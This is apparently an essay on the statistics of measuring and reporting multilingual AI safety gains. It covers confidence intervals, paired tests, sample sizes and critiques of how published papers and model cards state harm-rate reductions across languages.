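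The rate ratio needs a different calculation because it can't fall below zero, and its errors are lopsided. Statisticians therefore calculate the interval for its logarithm and convert the limits back. For paired prompts, the variance of the logarithm (the square of its standard error) is

prompts that changed / (harmful before × harmful after).

Lachin (2000) uses this formula in the program code for the textbook *Biostatistical Methods*. In L, it gives 48 / (80 × 56) = 0.0107, so the standard error is 0.104. The logarithm of the rate ratio, 0.70, is −0.357. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.560 and −0.154, which correspond to rate ratios of 0.57 and 0.86. The interval for the 30% relative reduction is therefore 14% to 43%.

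Suppose that in English, 13 prompts turned safe and 1 turned harmful, so harmful responses fell from 16 to 4. The variance is 14 / (16 × 4) = 0.219, about 20 times as large as in L.

| | English | Language L |
|---|---|---|
| Turned safe / turned harmful | 13 / 1 | 36 / 12 |
| Absolute reduction | 6 points | 12 points |
| 95% interval | 2.4 to 9.6 points | 5.4 to 18.6 points |
| Relative reduction | 75% | 30% |
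| 95% interval | 37% to 90% | 14% to 43% |

English has the narrower interval for the absolute reduction because few English prompts changed outcome. Its interval for the relative reduction is the wider one because only four harmful responses remained after the mitigation.

### Testing whether one language gained more

Both languages improved, but to show that one improved more than the other, the developer should calculate an interval for the difference between the two improvements. Comparing the languages' separate intervals by eye is unreliable, because they can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

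The absolute reduction was 6 points larger in L than in English. If the errors in the two languages are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.36² + 1.82²) = 3.8 points. The 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 13.5 points. The reduction was probably larger in L, but the data are also compatible with a slightly larger reduction in English.

On the relative scale, dividing the rate ratio in L by the rate ratio in English gives 0.70 / 0.25 = 2.8. The share of the original harm rate left after the mitigation was 2.8 times as large in L as in English. *Epidemiology of Rounding Error* gives the interval for such a ratio when the samples are independent. The variances of the two log rate ratios add up to 0.229, and the interval runs from 1.1 to 7.2. It excludes 1, which would mean equal relative reductions, even though the separate intervals for the two relative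 reductions overlap between 37% and 43%.

The developer therefore has some evidence that the relative reduction was larger in English, and weaker evidence that the absolute reduction was larger in L. Both can be true, as shown earlier. But the evidence about the relative reduction depends on very few English responses. If one of the 13 English prompts whose response became safe had still produced a harmful response, the ratio of rate ratios would have been 2.2, with an interval from 0.99 to 5.1.

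These calculations assume that the results in English and L are independent. That is reasonable if each language has its own native prompts, but doubtful if the prompts in L are translations of the English ones, because the mitigation may be more likely to fix a request in L if it fixes the same request in English. *The Epidemiologic Comparison of Two Correlated Relative Risks* handles a similar problem by subtracting twice the covariance, a measure of how much the two results vary together. Readers can't calculate the covariance from the separate published standard errors, as *Simple Methods of Determining Confidence Intervals for Functions of Estimates* points out in a medical context.

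A developer with the full results can subtract the change in English from the change in L for each request, then calculate the average difference and its standard error. Suppose all 13 requests that turned safe in English also turned safe in L, and the other changes affected different requests. The difference in gains is still 6 points, but its interval narrows to between 0.2 and 11.8, which is moderate evidence that L gained more. An analysis that assumed independence would have missed this evidence. If requests had tended to change in opposite directions in the two languages, that assumption would have made the interval too narrow.

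For the ratio of rate ratios, the developer can use a bootstrap. A computer randomly draws 200 requests from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping all four results for each request together, then recalculates the ratio. It does this thousands of times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases, resampling whole questions instead of individual wordings. But Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow in small tests. With only four harmful English responses after the mitigation, about 2% of the draws would contain none of them, and the ratio could not be calculated for those draws.

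### Seventy-five prompts in six languages

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, published in September 2026, shows how repeated prompts complicate a comparison between languages. Its test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began with 100 prompts from HarmBench, but the paper leaves out 25 about copyright because they measured ability more than safety. The model reproduced song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba. The remaining 75 prompts were 50 standard requests and 25 contextual ones, which come with background text.

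The judge labelled none of the 75 English responses unsafe, compared with 35 (9.3%) of the 375 responses in the other five languages. Fisher's exact test, which checks whether two groups have different rates, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.0013. The paper presents this pooled result as its strongest defensible claim.

However, the test treats the 375 responses as independent, when they are answers to only 75 requests. If a request is hard to recognise as dangerous in Hindi, it may be hard in Bengali too, so the second failure adds less information than a failure on a new request. The results suggest that this happened, since the 25 contextual requests account for 24 of the 35 unsafe responses.

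The paper reports only totals for each language, but these limit how much the failures could overlap: the 35 unsafe responses came from at least 10 and at most 35 different requests. An evaluator who clusters by prompt first averages the five responses to each request, then calculates the standard error from the 75 averages. The margin around 9.3% would be about 6.0 points with as much overlap as possible and 2.3 points with none, compared with 2.9 points when all 375 responses are treated as independent. The interval excludes zero in either case, so there is still evidence of a gap in this model, but the probability of 0.0013 is not reliable.

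Miller gives the example of MGSM, a mathematics test with the same 250 problems in each of ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 2,500 / 1.88², or about 700, independent ones. The loss may be larger or smaller for safety prompts.

Testing each language separately against English avoids the pooling problem. No English response was unsafe, so whenever a request's two responses differ, the English one is safe and the other is unsafe. The number of unsafe responses in each language is therefore enough to calculate the exact and mid-p versions of McNemar's test.

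| Language | Unsafe, of 75 | 95% Wilson interval | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% to 4.9% | – | – |
| Swahili | 8 | 5.5% to 19.7% | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Bengali | 8 | 5.5% to 19.7% | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Hindi | 7 | 4.6% to 18.0% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Yoruba | 7 | 4.6% to 18.0% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Tagalog | 5 | 2.9% to 14.7% | 0.063 | 0.031 |

The intervals for the five languages overlap almost completely, so the test can't rank them. The five comparisons also don't confirm the finding independently, because they all use the same 75 English responses. If another sample of requests had produced two unsafe answers in English and the other rates had stayed the same, all five gaps would have shrunk. The p-values also assume the judge's labels are correct, but no Yoruba speaker checked the unsafe labels in Yoruba.

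With an English rate of zero, the relative gap is undefined and the variance formula for the log rate ratio fails. Among prompts that fail in only one of the two languages, the interval for the ratio of Swahili-only to English-only failures still has a lower limit of 1.7, but it has no upper limit. This is a conditional odds ratio, not the ratio of the two harm rates, so it can't replace the missing relative figure.

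### Testing many languages at once

Each language tested adds another chance of a false alarm. If a mitigation does nothing and a developer tests it in 20 languages at the 5% level, one language on average will show a statistically significant change. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Half of these false alarms would look like improvements, and a developer could easily present one as a success.

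The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For the table's five comparisons with English, the threshold becomes 1%. The differences from English are significant for Swahili and Bengali with either test, for Hindi and Yoruba only with the mid-p test, and for Tagalog with neither. Five unsafe responses are too few to rule out chance for Tagalog at this threshold, but its harm rate may still differ from the English rate.

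Bonferroni is still valid when the tests share prompts, but it can be stricter than necessary. *Simultaneous confidence interval construction for many-to-one of proportion ratios* (Zhang and Ma, 2024) develops more specialized methods for comparing several groups with one reference group, using correlated data from patients' paired eyes or ears. Comparing many languages with English has a similar structure, except that the results are also correlated across languages.

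The correction should cover every language the developer tested, including those left out of the announcement. In the Language L example, the p-value of 0.0005 would remain significant even after a correction for 20 languages, which sets the threshold at 0.0025. The evidence that English had the larger relative reduction is weaker. Its p-value of about 0.03 would not be significant after a correction for even two comparisons.

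### Fourteen prompts per language

Very small tests can detect large gaps but are poor at ranking languages. LSR, Faruna's benchmark for West African languages, sent 14 prompts per language to Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026, at temperature 0. Each prompt in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo or Igala had an English partner, and a keyword check identified refusals.

The paper gives only approximate rates. The closest whole-number counts are 13 refusals out of 14 in English, 8 in Yoruba, 7 in Igbo, 6 in Hausa and 5 in Igala. With those counts, the Wilson interval for the refusal rate is 33% to 79% in Yoruba and 16% to 61% in Igala.

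The gap between English and Igala is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. The exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.008 or 0.021, depending on whether the model refused the Igala version of the one prompt it answered in English. For English and Yoruba, the p-value is 0.063 or 0.125. Yoruba and Igala differ by only three refusals, so the p-value would be 0.25 even if every change went in the same direction. Fourteen prompts can't establish the order of the four languages, which Faruna argues matches their presence in training data. The claim that refusals fell consistently across four categories of harm has even less support, because each category averages only three or four prompts per language.

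The English requests were direct, while their counterparts in the other languages expressed the same intent through a cultural or historical framing. The pairs therefore differ in both language and framing, and adding more prompts would not fix that. Faruna argues that language is the main cause and reports that the model also refused culturally framed prompts in English at high rates, but doesn't give those rates. Running the framed version of every prompt in English as well would separate the two effects.

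Faruna acknowledges that the set is small and recommends at least 50 prompts per language. With 50 prompts and a rate near 50%, the margin of error would still be about 14 points.

### Repeated runs

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, points out that two runs of the same model can therefore differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In the before-and-after test, these random changes go in both directions, so they widen the interval but don't produce a reduction on average. A developer can measure them by running the old model twice on the same prompts and counting the changes.

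Miller divides the variance of a measured rate into two parts. Let V be the variance between prompts in their chance of a harmful response, W the average variance between responses to the same prompt, and K the number of runs per prompt. The variance of the overall rate is then

(V + W / K) / n.

More runs reduce only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, the smallest difference between two models that the test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one run to 7.5 with ten. Further runs would help little, because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of questions. If every prompt in a safety test either always or never drew a harmful response, W would be zero and extra runs would not reduce the error.

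When a developer runs the same 200 prompts ten times, the 2,000 results are not independent observations. The developer should average the ten results for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

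Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as an easier way to remove the variation between runs, unless the developer wants to study the model at that setting. At temperature 0, a prompt with a 60% chance of a harmful response might always draw one, and a prompt with a 40% chance might never do so. This increases the differences between prompts, which extra runs can't reduce. In one of Miller's examples, the variance due to these differences triples at temperature 0.

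### Choosing the number of prompts

A developer should decide which claim to test before deciding how many prompts to use. If δ is the difference to be detected and v is the variance of the result for each prompt, Miller's formula for the number of prompts is

n = 7.85 × v / δ².

With the constant 7.85, a test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. For a reduction in one language, v is the share of prompts whose result changes, minus δ². In L, the result changed for 24% of the prompts and the reduction was 12 points, so v is 0.24 − 0.12² = 0.226 and n is 123.

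The next table assumes that the true effects equal those in the example. Its third row applies the same reasoning to the logarithm of the ratio of rate ratios.

| Claim | Prompts needed per language |
|---|---|
| The harm rate in L fell (by 12 points) | 123 |
| The harm rate in English fell (by 6 points) | 145 |
| The relative reduction was larger in English (ratio of 2.8) | 340 |
| The absolute reduction was larger in L (by 6 points), separate prompts | 637 |
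| The same, with translated prompts and all 13 English successes shared | 385 |

The developer's 200 prompts were enough to test for an improvement in either language, but too few to compare the improvements reliably. With separate prompts in each language, a real 6-point advantage for L would have produced a significant result only about 35% of the time, so an inconclusive result from a test this size is poor evidence that a mitigation works equally well in both languages.

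Detecting a smaller effect takes far more prompts. If outcomes change on 10% of prompts and the true reduction is 3 points, the developer needs about 860 prompts. Miller calculates 969 in a similar example and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 independent questions. Translations and paraphrases of the same request don't count as independent.

The formula can also show what reduction an existing test can detect. If 24% of prompts change, as in L, a test with 75 prompts has an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 15 points. With 14 prompts, only three or four would be expected to change, and even if all of those turned safe, neither the exact test nor the mid-p test would reach the 5% level.

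## Reporting a safety gain

Many publications report how much a mitigation lowered the harm rate but not the rates themselves. Some also leave it unclear whether "20%" means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the baseline rate.

### Points written as per cent

*SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes a model safer without further training. The method looks for neurons, the small computing units inside a model, that respond more to aggressive text than to other text in all seven languages studied. Software monitors these neurons while the model writes. If their activity rises above a threshold, the software dampens them and pushes the model's internal state towards one typical of non-aggressive text. If the activity stays high, the user gets a fixed refusal. The languages are English, Spanish, German, French, Italian, Chinese and Japanese, so none is low-resource.

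For the chat version of Mistral 7B in English, the paper claims a "40.12% absolute reduction" in unsafe responses. The same paragraph describes other falls as "over 50 percentage points", and the table lists differences between rates, so the 40.12% must also be in percentage points. Within the phrase itself, only the word "absolute" indicates this, so shortening it to "cut unsafe responses by 40%" would turn it into a relative reduction. The phrase "absolute relative change" in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* is even harder to interpret.

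Basu and colleagues' table gives no baseline rates, but the reported reductions limit what they could have been. The English rate fell by 40.12 points, so its baseline was between 40.12% and 100%, and the relative reduction was between 40% and 100%. The German rate fell by 26.49 points, so its relative reduction was between 26% and 100%. The absolute reduction was larger in English, but the relative reduction could have been larger in either language.

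The limits are even less informative for small changes. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B improved by 14.60 points in Japanese and by only 1.05 to 2.80 points in the other six languages. The text gives only the Japanese figure, as "up to". The 1.05-point improvement in English could be almost all of a very low harm rate or a tiny part of a high one.

The paper's human evaluation has a similar problem. Annotators compared SEDATE's responses with those of a model that had only a safety reminder in its prompt. The paper reports that SEDATE was at least as safe on 76% of the prompts. This figure combines wins and ties, so a method that was exactly as safe as the alternative on every prompt would score 100%.

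Researchers also omit units and baselines when they summarise each other's work. In their literature review, Lemofouet and colleagues report that one safety filter improved the success rate against attacks by 48% over an older filter. If the older filter stopped half of the attacks, the new one would stop 74% if the gain is relative and 98% if it is absolute. They also report that a training method reduced toxicity by 99%, but don't give the starting level.

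### Rates before and after in *Soteria*

*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) reports much more. Its method adjusts about 3% of a model's parameters, in the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that matter most for a given language. For a variant that uses a single set of heads for all languages, the paper gives harm rates before and after the change for 12 languages, four models and two sets of prompts, or 96 pairs of rates. GPT-4o judged the responses.

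The next table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on the MultiJail prompts in English and the three languages that the paper classes as low-resource. The reductions are calculated from the printed rates.

| Language | Before | After | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43% | 26% | 17 points | 40% |
| Tamil | 52% | 22% | 30 points | 58% |
| Telugu | 30% | 16% | 14 points | 47% |
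| Bengali | 34% | 32% | 2 points | 6% |

English had a larger absolute reduction than Telugu but a smaller relative one. This is the reverse of the Language L example, because here English had the higher baseline. Tamil improved more than English on both measures, and Bengali improved less on both. An author could therefore support almost any conclusion by choosing which low-resource language to report. Averaging the three low-resource languages would hide these differences. Their mean harm rate fell from 38.7% to 23.3%, a relative reduction of 40%, which matches English's even though Bengali barely improved.

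Sampling error might explain why the two measures disagree for English and Telugu, but rounding can't. If the results in the two languages were independent, the 3-point difference between their absolute reductions would have a margin of error of at least 5.6 points with MultiJail's 315 prompts. Readers can't calculate the exact margin because the paper doesn't report how many responses changed in each direction. The paper also excludes responses that GPT-4o declined to judge, without giving their number.

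The prompts aren't fully matched either. MultiJail includes human translations into Bengali but not into Tamil or Telugu, so the researchers used Google Translate for those two. Differences in translation quality could explain part of the contrast between Bengali and the other two languages.

Because the paper reports the rates, readers can check its claims. Banerjee and colleagues write that the shared-heads variant consistently lowered harm rates across all languages and models. But on XThreatBench, their own set of prompts, the variant raised Phi-3.5-mini's harm rate in five of the 12 languages (Arabic, Thai, Bulgarian, Bengali and Telugu). In Thai, the rate rose from 5% to 16%. The average over all 12 languages rose from 10.8% to 11.3%. The example in the paper's text is English, where the rate fell from 7% to 2%.

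On a third set of prompts, XSafety, the paper's text describes Mistral's unsafe rate in Arabic as "remarkably low", but that rate had risen from 8% to 10%. The paper does mark increases in red in its tables.

The main version of the method adjusts different heads for each language. The paper presents its MultiJail results as bar charts and describes them in ranges. According to the text, baselines in low-resource languages often exceeded 60%, the method reduced them by 15–30%, and the final rate rarely fell below 40%. These must be relative reductions, because taking 30 points off 60% would leave 30%. But the baselines don't match the table for the shared-heads variant, which starts from the same unmodified models. In that table, the highest baseline in a low-resource language is 52%, and the average over the four models is 26%, slightly below the 29% in high-resource languages.

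Basu and colleagues later tested Soteria against their own method, using different prompts and a different judge. That judge gives each response a cost score, which is higher for more harmful content. Across four chat models and seven languages, Soteria raised the average score in 26 of 28 cases. Two researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation. The earlier and later results can both be true, because the prompts were different and a cost score is not a harm rate. But the later result suggests that a gain on one test may not carry over to another, so a report should name the prompts and the judge.

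### Model cards that give only the change

Developers often disclose less than researchers do. Google DeepMind publishes a model card, a short document on a model's design and testing, with each new Gemini model. Its index, *Model cards*, lists four for the main Flash models between May and September 2026. Each card compares the new model with its predecessor on several automated safety tests, including one described only as covering "multiple languages".

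The four Google DeepMind cards label the changes differently. *Gemini 3.5 Flash* uses per cent signs. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* also uses them, but under a heading that reads "percentage point increase/decrease". *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) use "pp", for percentage points. All four describe the figures as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease in performance", although a lower score is better on the safety tests.

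| New model | Compared with | Text safety | Multilingual safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9% | −2.6% |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35% | −5.45% |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17pp | −0.48pp |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4pp | +5.4pp |

The newest card gives its multilingual result as a rise of 5.4 points. If the score is the share of responses that break Google's policies, the new rate must be at least 5.4%, but the relative increase depends on 3.7 Flash's rate, which the card doesn't give. A rate of 5% would have more than doubled, while a rate of 50% would have risen by about 11%. The card also doesn't name the languages or give their weights. With ten equally weighted languages, an average rise of 5.4 points could mean 5.4 points in each language, or 54 points in one and no change in the other nine.

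Google DeepMind describes this result as having "regressed slightly". In July, the company wrote that 3.6 Flash "outperforms" its predecessor on multilingual safety after an improvement of almost the same size. According to the September card, staff reviewed the flagged responses and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". Specialist teams that tested the model by hand also found its content safety similar to or better than that of 3.7 Flash. Both checks are useful, but a response can break the policy without being egregious, and without counts a reader can't tell how much of the 5.4 points remains after removing the false positives.

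The card reports the rate of unjustified refusals, which many papers omit. That rate rose by 1.1 points, which would normally suggest a more cautious model, so the multilingual result is not simply due to the model becoming more permissive.

Adding up the changes across cards would be a mistake, because Google DeepMind revises its tests between releases and warns that the latest results are not directly comparable with those on earlier cards. The last three multilingual results sum to −0.5 points, but this doesn't establish that 3.8 Flash is about as safe as 3.5 Flash. If each card gave the rates for both the new model and its predecessor, 3.7 Flash's rate would appear on two cards, and readers could see how much the revised test had changed it. They could also notice a slow decline in safety over several releases, which might look negligible in each separate comparison.

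Readers would learn even less from a grade relative to a reference system. Suppose a benchmark gave its top grade to any system with less than half the harm rate of a reference model in the same language. If the reference model had harm rates of 60% in Language L and 3% in English, a system with rates of 28% in L and 2% in English would get the top grade only in L. The grade would be fair as a comparison with the reference model, but a reader might conclude that the system was safer in L than in English.

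### Averages and missing languages

In their 2025 survey of almost 300 safety publications, Yong and colleagues recommend reporting the result for the worst-performing language as well as the average. They demonstrate this with earlier researchers' "harmlessness" scores (higher is better) for models from 2022 and 2023.

| Model | Languages scored | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
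| PaLM-2 | 10 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama-2 | 8 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 10 | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

ChatGPT had the best average, but PaLM-2 had the higher minimum. Vicuna's average was 69.3, but its Bengali figure was only 18.4. Yong and colleagues warn that such averages can create a false sense of safety.

Both columns also depend on which languages have a score. Llama-2 has none in Arabic or Bengali, two of Vicuna's three weakest languages. Over the eight languages the two models share, Vicuna's average rises to 78.9, slightly above Llama-2's. ChatGPT's minimum over those eight languages is 79.0, well above PaLM-2's 70.1. The worst-language figure is comparable only between models tested in the same languages, so a report should list every language, including any without a result.

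Authors often don't even name the language they studied. Yong and colleagues found that 50.6% of English-only publications never mentioned English. They also ask developers to test models in languages beyond those used in safety training, and to publish a disclaimer for any language that training didn't cover. For example, Meta's report on Llama 3 covers red-teaming in eight languages, but other developers have since adapted the model for Indonesian, which is not one of them.

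### A minimum report

The following entries are enough for a reader to check a claimed gain and compare it between languages.

| Entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| Harm rates before and after, with counts | Every other measure starts from these, and a change alone doesn't reveal the baseline |
| Absolute and relative reduction, with intervals | The two can rank languages differently, and either ranking may be due to chance |
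| Source of the prompts and how they were matched | Poor translations or a different mix of topics can create or hide a gap |
| Non-answers before and after | A model can seem safer because it produces more gibberish |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | A model that refuses everything has a harm rate of zero |
| The judge's errors in each language, before and after | A judge that misses more harm after the change exaggerates the gain |
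| Attempts per prompt, model settings, system prompt and filters | Any of these can change the harm rate of the same model |
| Every language tested, including those that got worse | Readers can't otherwise tell whether the developer picked the best results |
| Weights behind any average, and the worst language | The same rates can give very different averages |

The table below is such a report for the invented example, with a third language, M, in which the harm rate rose. In cells with a slash, the first entry is from before the mitigation and the second is from after.

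| | English | Language L | Language M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful before | 16 of 200 (8%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Harmful after | 4 of 200 (2%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Absolute reduction (95% interval) | 6 points (2.4 to 9.6) | 12 points (5.4 to 18.6) | −2 points (−4.4 to 0.4) |
| Relative reduction (95% interval) | 75% (37% to 90%) | 30% (14% to 43%) | −200% (−1,100% to 25%) |
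| Non-answers | 0 / 0 | 40 / 40 | 0 / 0 |
| Harmless prompts refused, of 100 | 4 / 5 | 10 / 12 | 5 / 5 |
| Harmful responses that the judge caught | 15 of 16 / 4 of 4 | 64 of 80 / 45 of 56 | 2 of 2 / 5 of 6 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flagged | 4 of 184 / 4 of 196 | 6 of 120 / 7 of 144 | 6 of 198 / 6 of 194 |

The remaining entries fit in a short note:

*The prompts are 200 English requests and their translations into L and M, which native speakers checked. Each prompt received one response, at the same temperature and with the same system prompt before and after, and no filter. Native speakers labelled every response without knowing which version had written it, and the harm rates use their labels. We tested no other languages. With equal weights, the average harm rate fell from 16.3% to 11%. The worst language was L both before and after. On a separate set of 200 prompts written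 in L, the harm rate fell from 30% to 27%, a reduction of 3 points (−1.6 to 7.6).*

This information shows that the model didn't produce more gibberish in L, that it refused only slightly more harmless prompts, and that the judge missed about a fifth of the harmful responses there. The intervals show that the increase in M could be due to chance, so the developer doesn't have to leave M out.

The report supports this summary for L:

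*On 200 translated harmful requests, the harm rate in Language L fell from 40% to 28%, a fall of 12 percentage points or 30%.*

The word "translated" matters because the result for prompts written in L was much weaker. A summary of the whole test would also need to include the falls in English and the rise in M.

A developer could use the same data to write, "The new model gives up to 75% fewer harmful answers across three languages." The 75% is correct for English, but a reader would probably expect a similar reduction in L, where it was 30%. The reader also couldn't tell from "up to" that harmful answers increased in M.

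Another misleading version would be *"Speakers of low-resource languages benefit most, with twice the safety improvement of English."* L's improvement is twice that of English in percentage points, but this version omits L's smaller relative reduction and its remaining 28% harm rate. It also generalizes from one language to low-resource languages as a whole.

### Length, attackers and cost

If such a report is too long, as it may be for a model that supports dozens of languages, developers can move most of it to an appendix or a spreadsheet with one row per language. Banerjee and colleagues fitted 96 pairs of harm rates into a single table, and Google DeepMind could replace each change on its model cards with two rates by adding one column. If there is room for only one line, it should name the language and give both rates and the number of prompts. A developer could also publish a file with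 no harmful text, only a code for each prompt and its labels before and after in every language. Readers could then calculate the paired intervals themselves.

Publishing rates by language might also help attackers, because a table of 50 languages would save them the work of finding the weakest. For most kinds of harm, this advantage is fairly small. In 2023, researchers found GPT-4's weak languages with ordinary translation software, and an attacker could do the same. People who use the model in Yoruba or Khmer are much less likely to run such a test, and they need the results to decide how far to trust the model. Yong and colleagues argue similarly for disclaimers, which would let communities make informed decisions about using a model.

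The objection is stronger for rare but very severe harms, such as help with weapons. For these, a developer could give the rates for each language to outside evaluators and publish only broad ranges, or delay publishing the rates until it has fixed the weakness. In either case, it can withhold the prompts and responses, which would help an attacker more than the rates would.

Cost is the most serious practical obstacle. Labelling 200 responses before and 200 after in each of 20 languages requires 8,000 labels, or about 133 hours at one minute per response. A large developer can afford that, but a university team may not be able to. For some languages, finding qualified speakers may be harder than paying them.

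A team with a small budget should spend it first on human labels for the languages about which it makes the strongest claims, because very small samples in every language are less useful. Basu and colleagues had people compare ten pairs of responses in each of seven languages. In English, SEDATE was at least as safe in eight of the ten, but the 95% interval for that share runs from 49% to 94%. For languages without human labels, the team can still publish the judge's rates, marked as unchecked, so readers know which results come from software alone.
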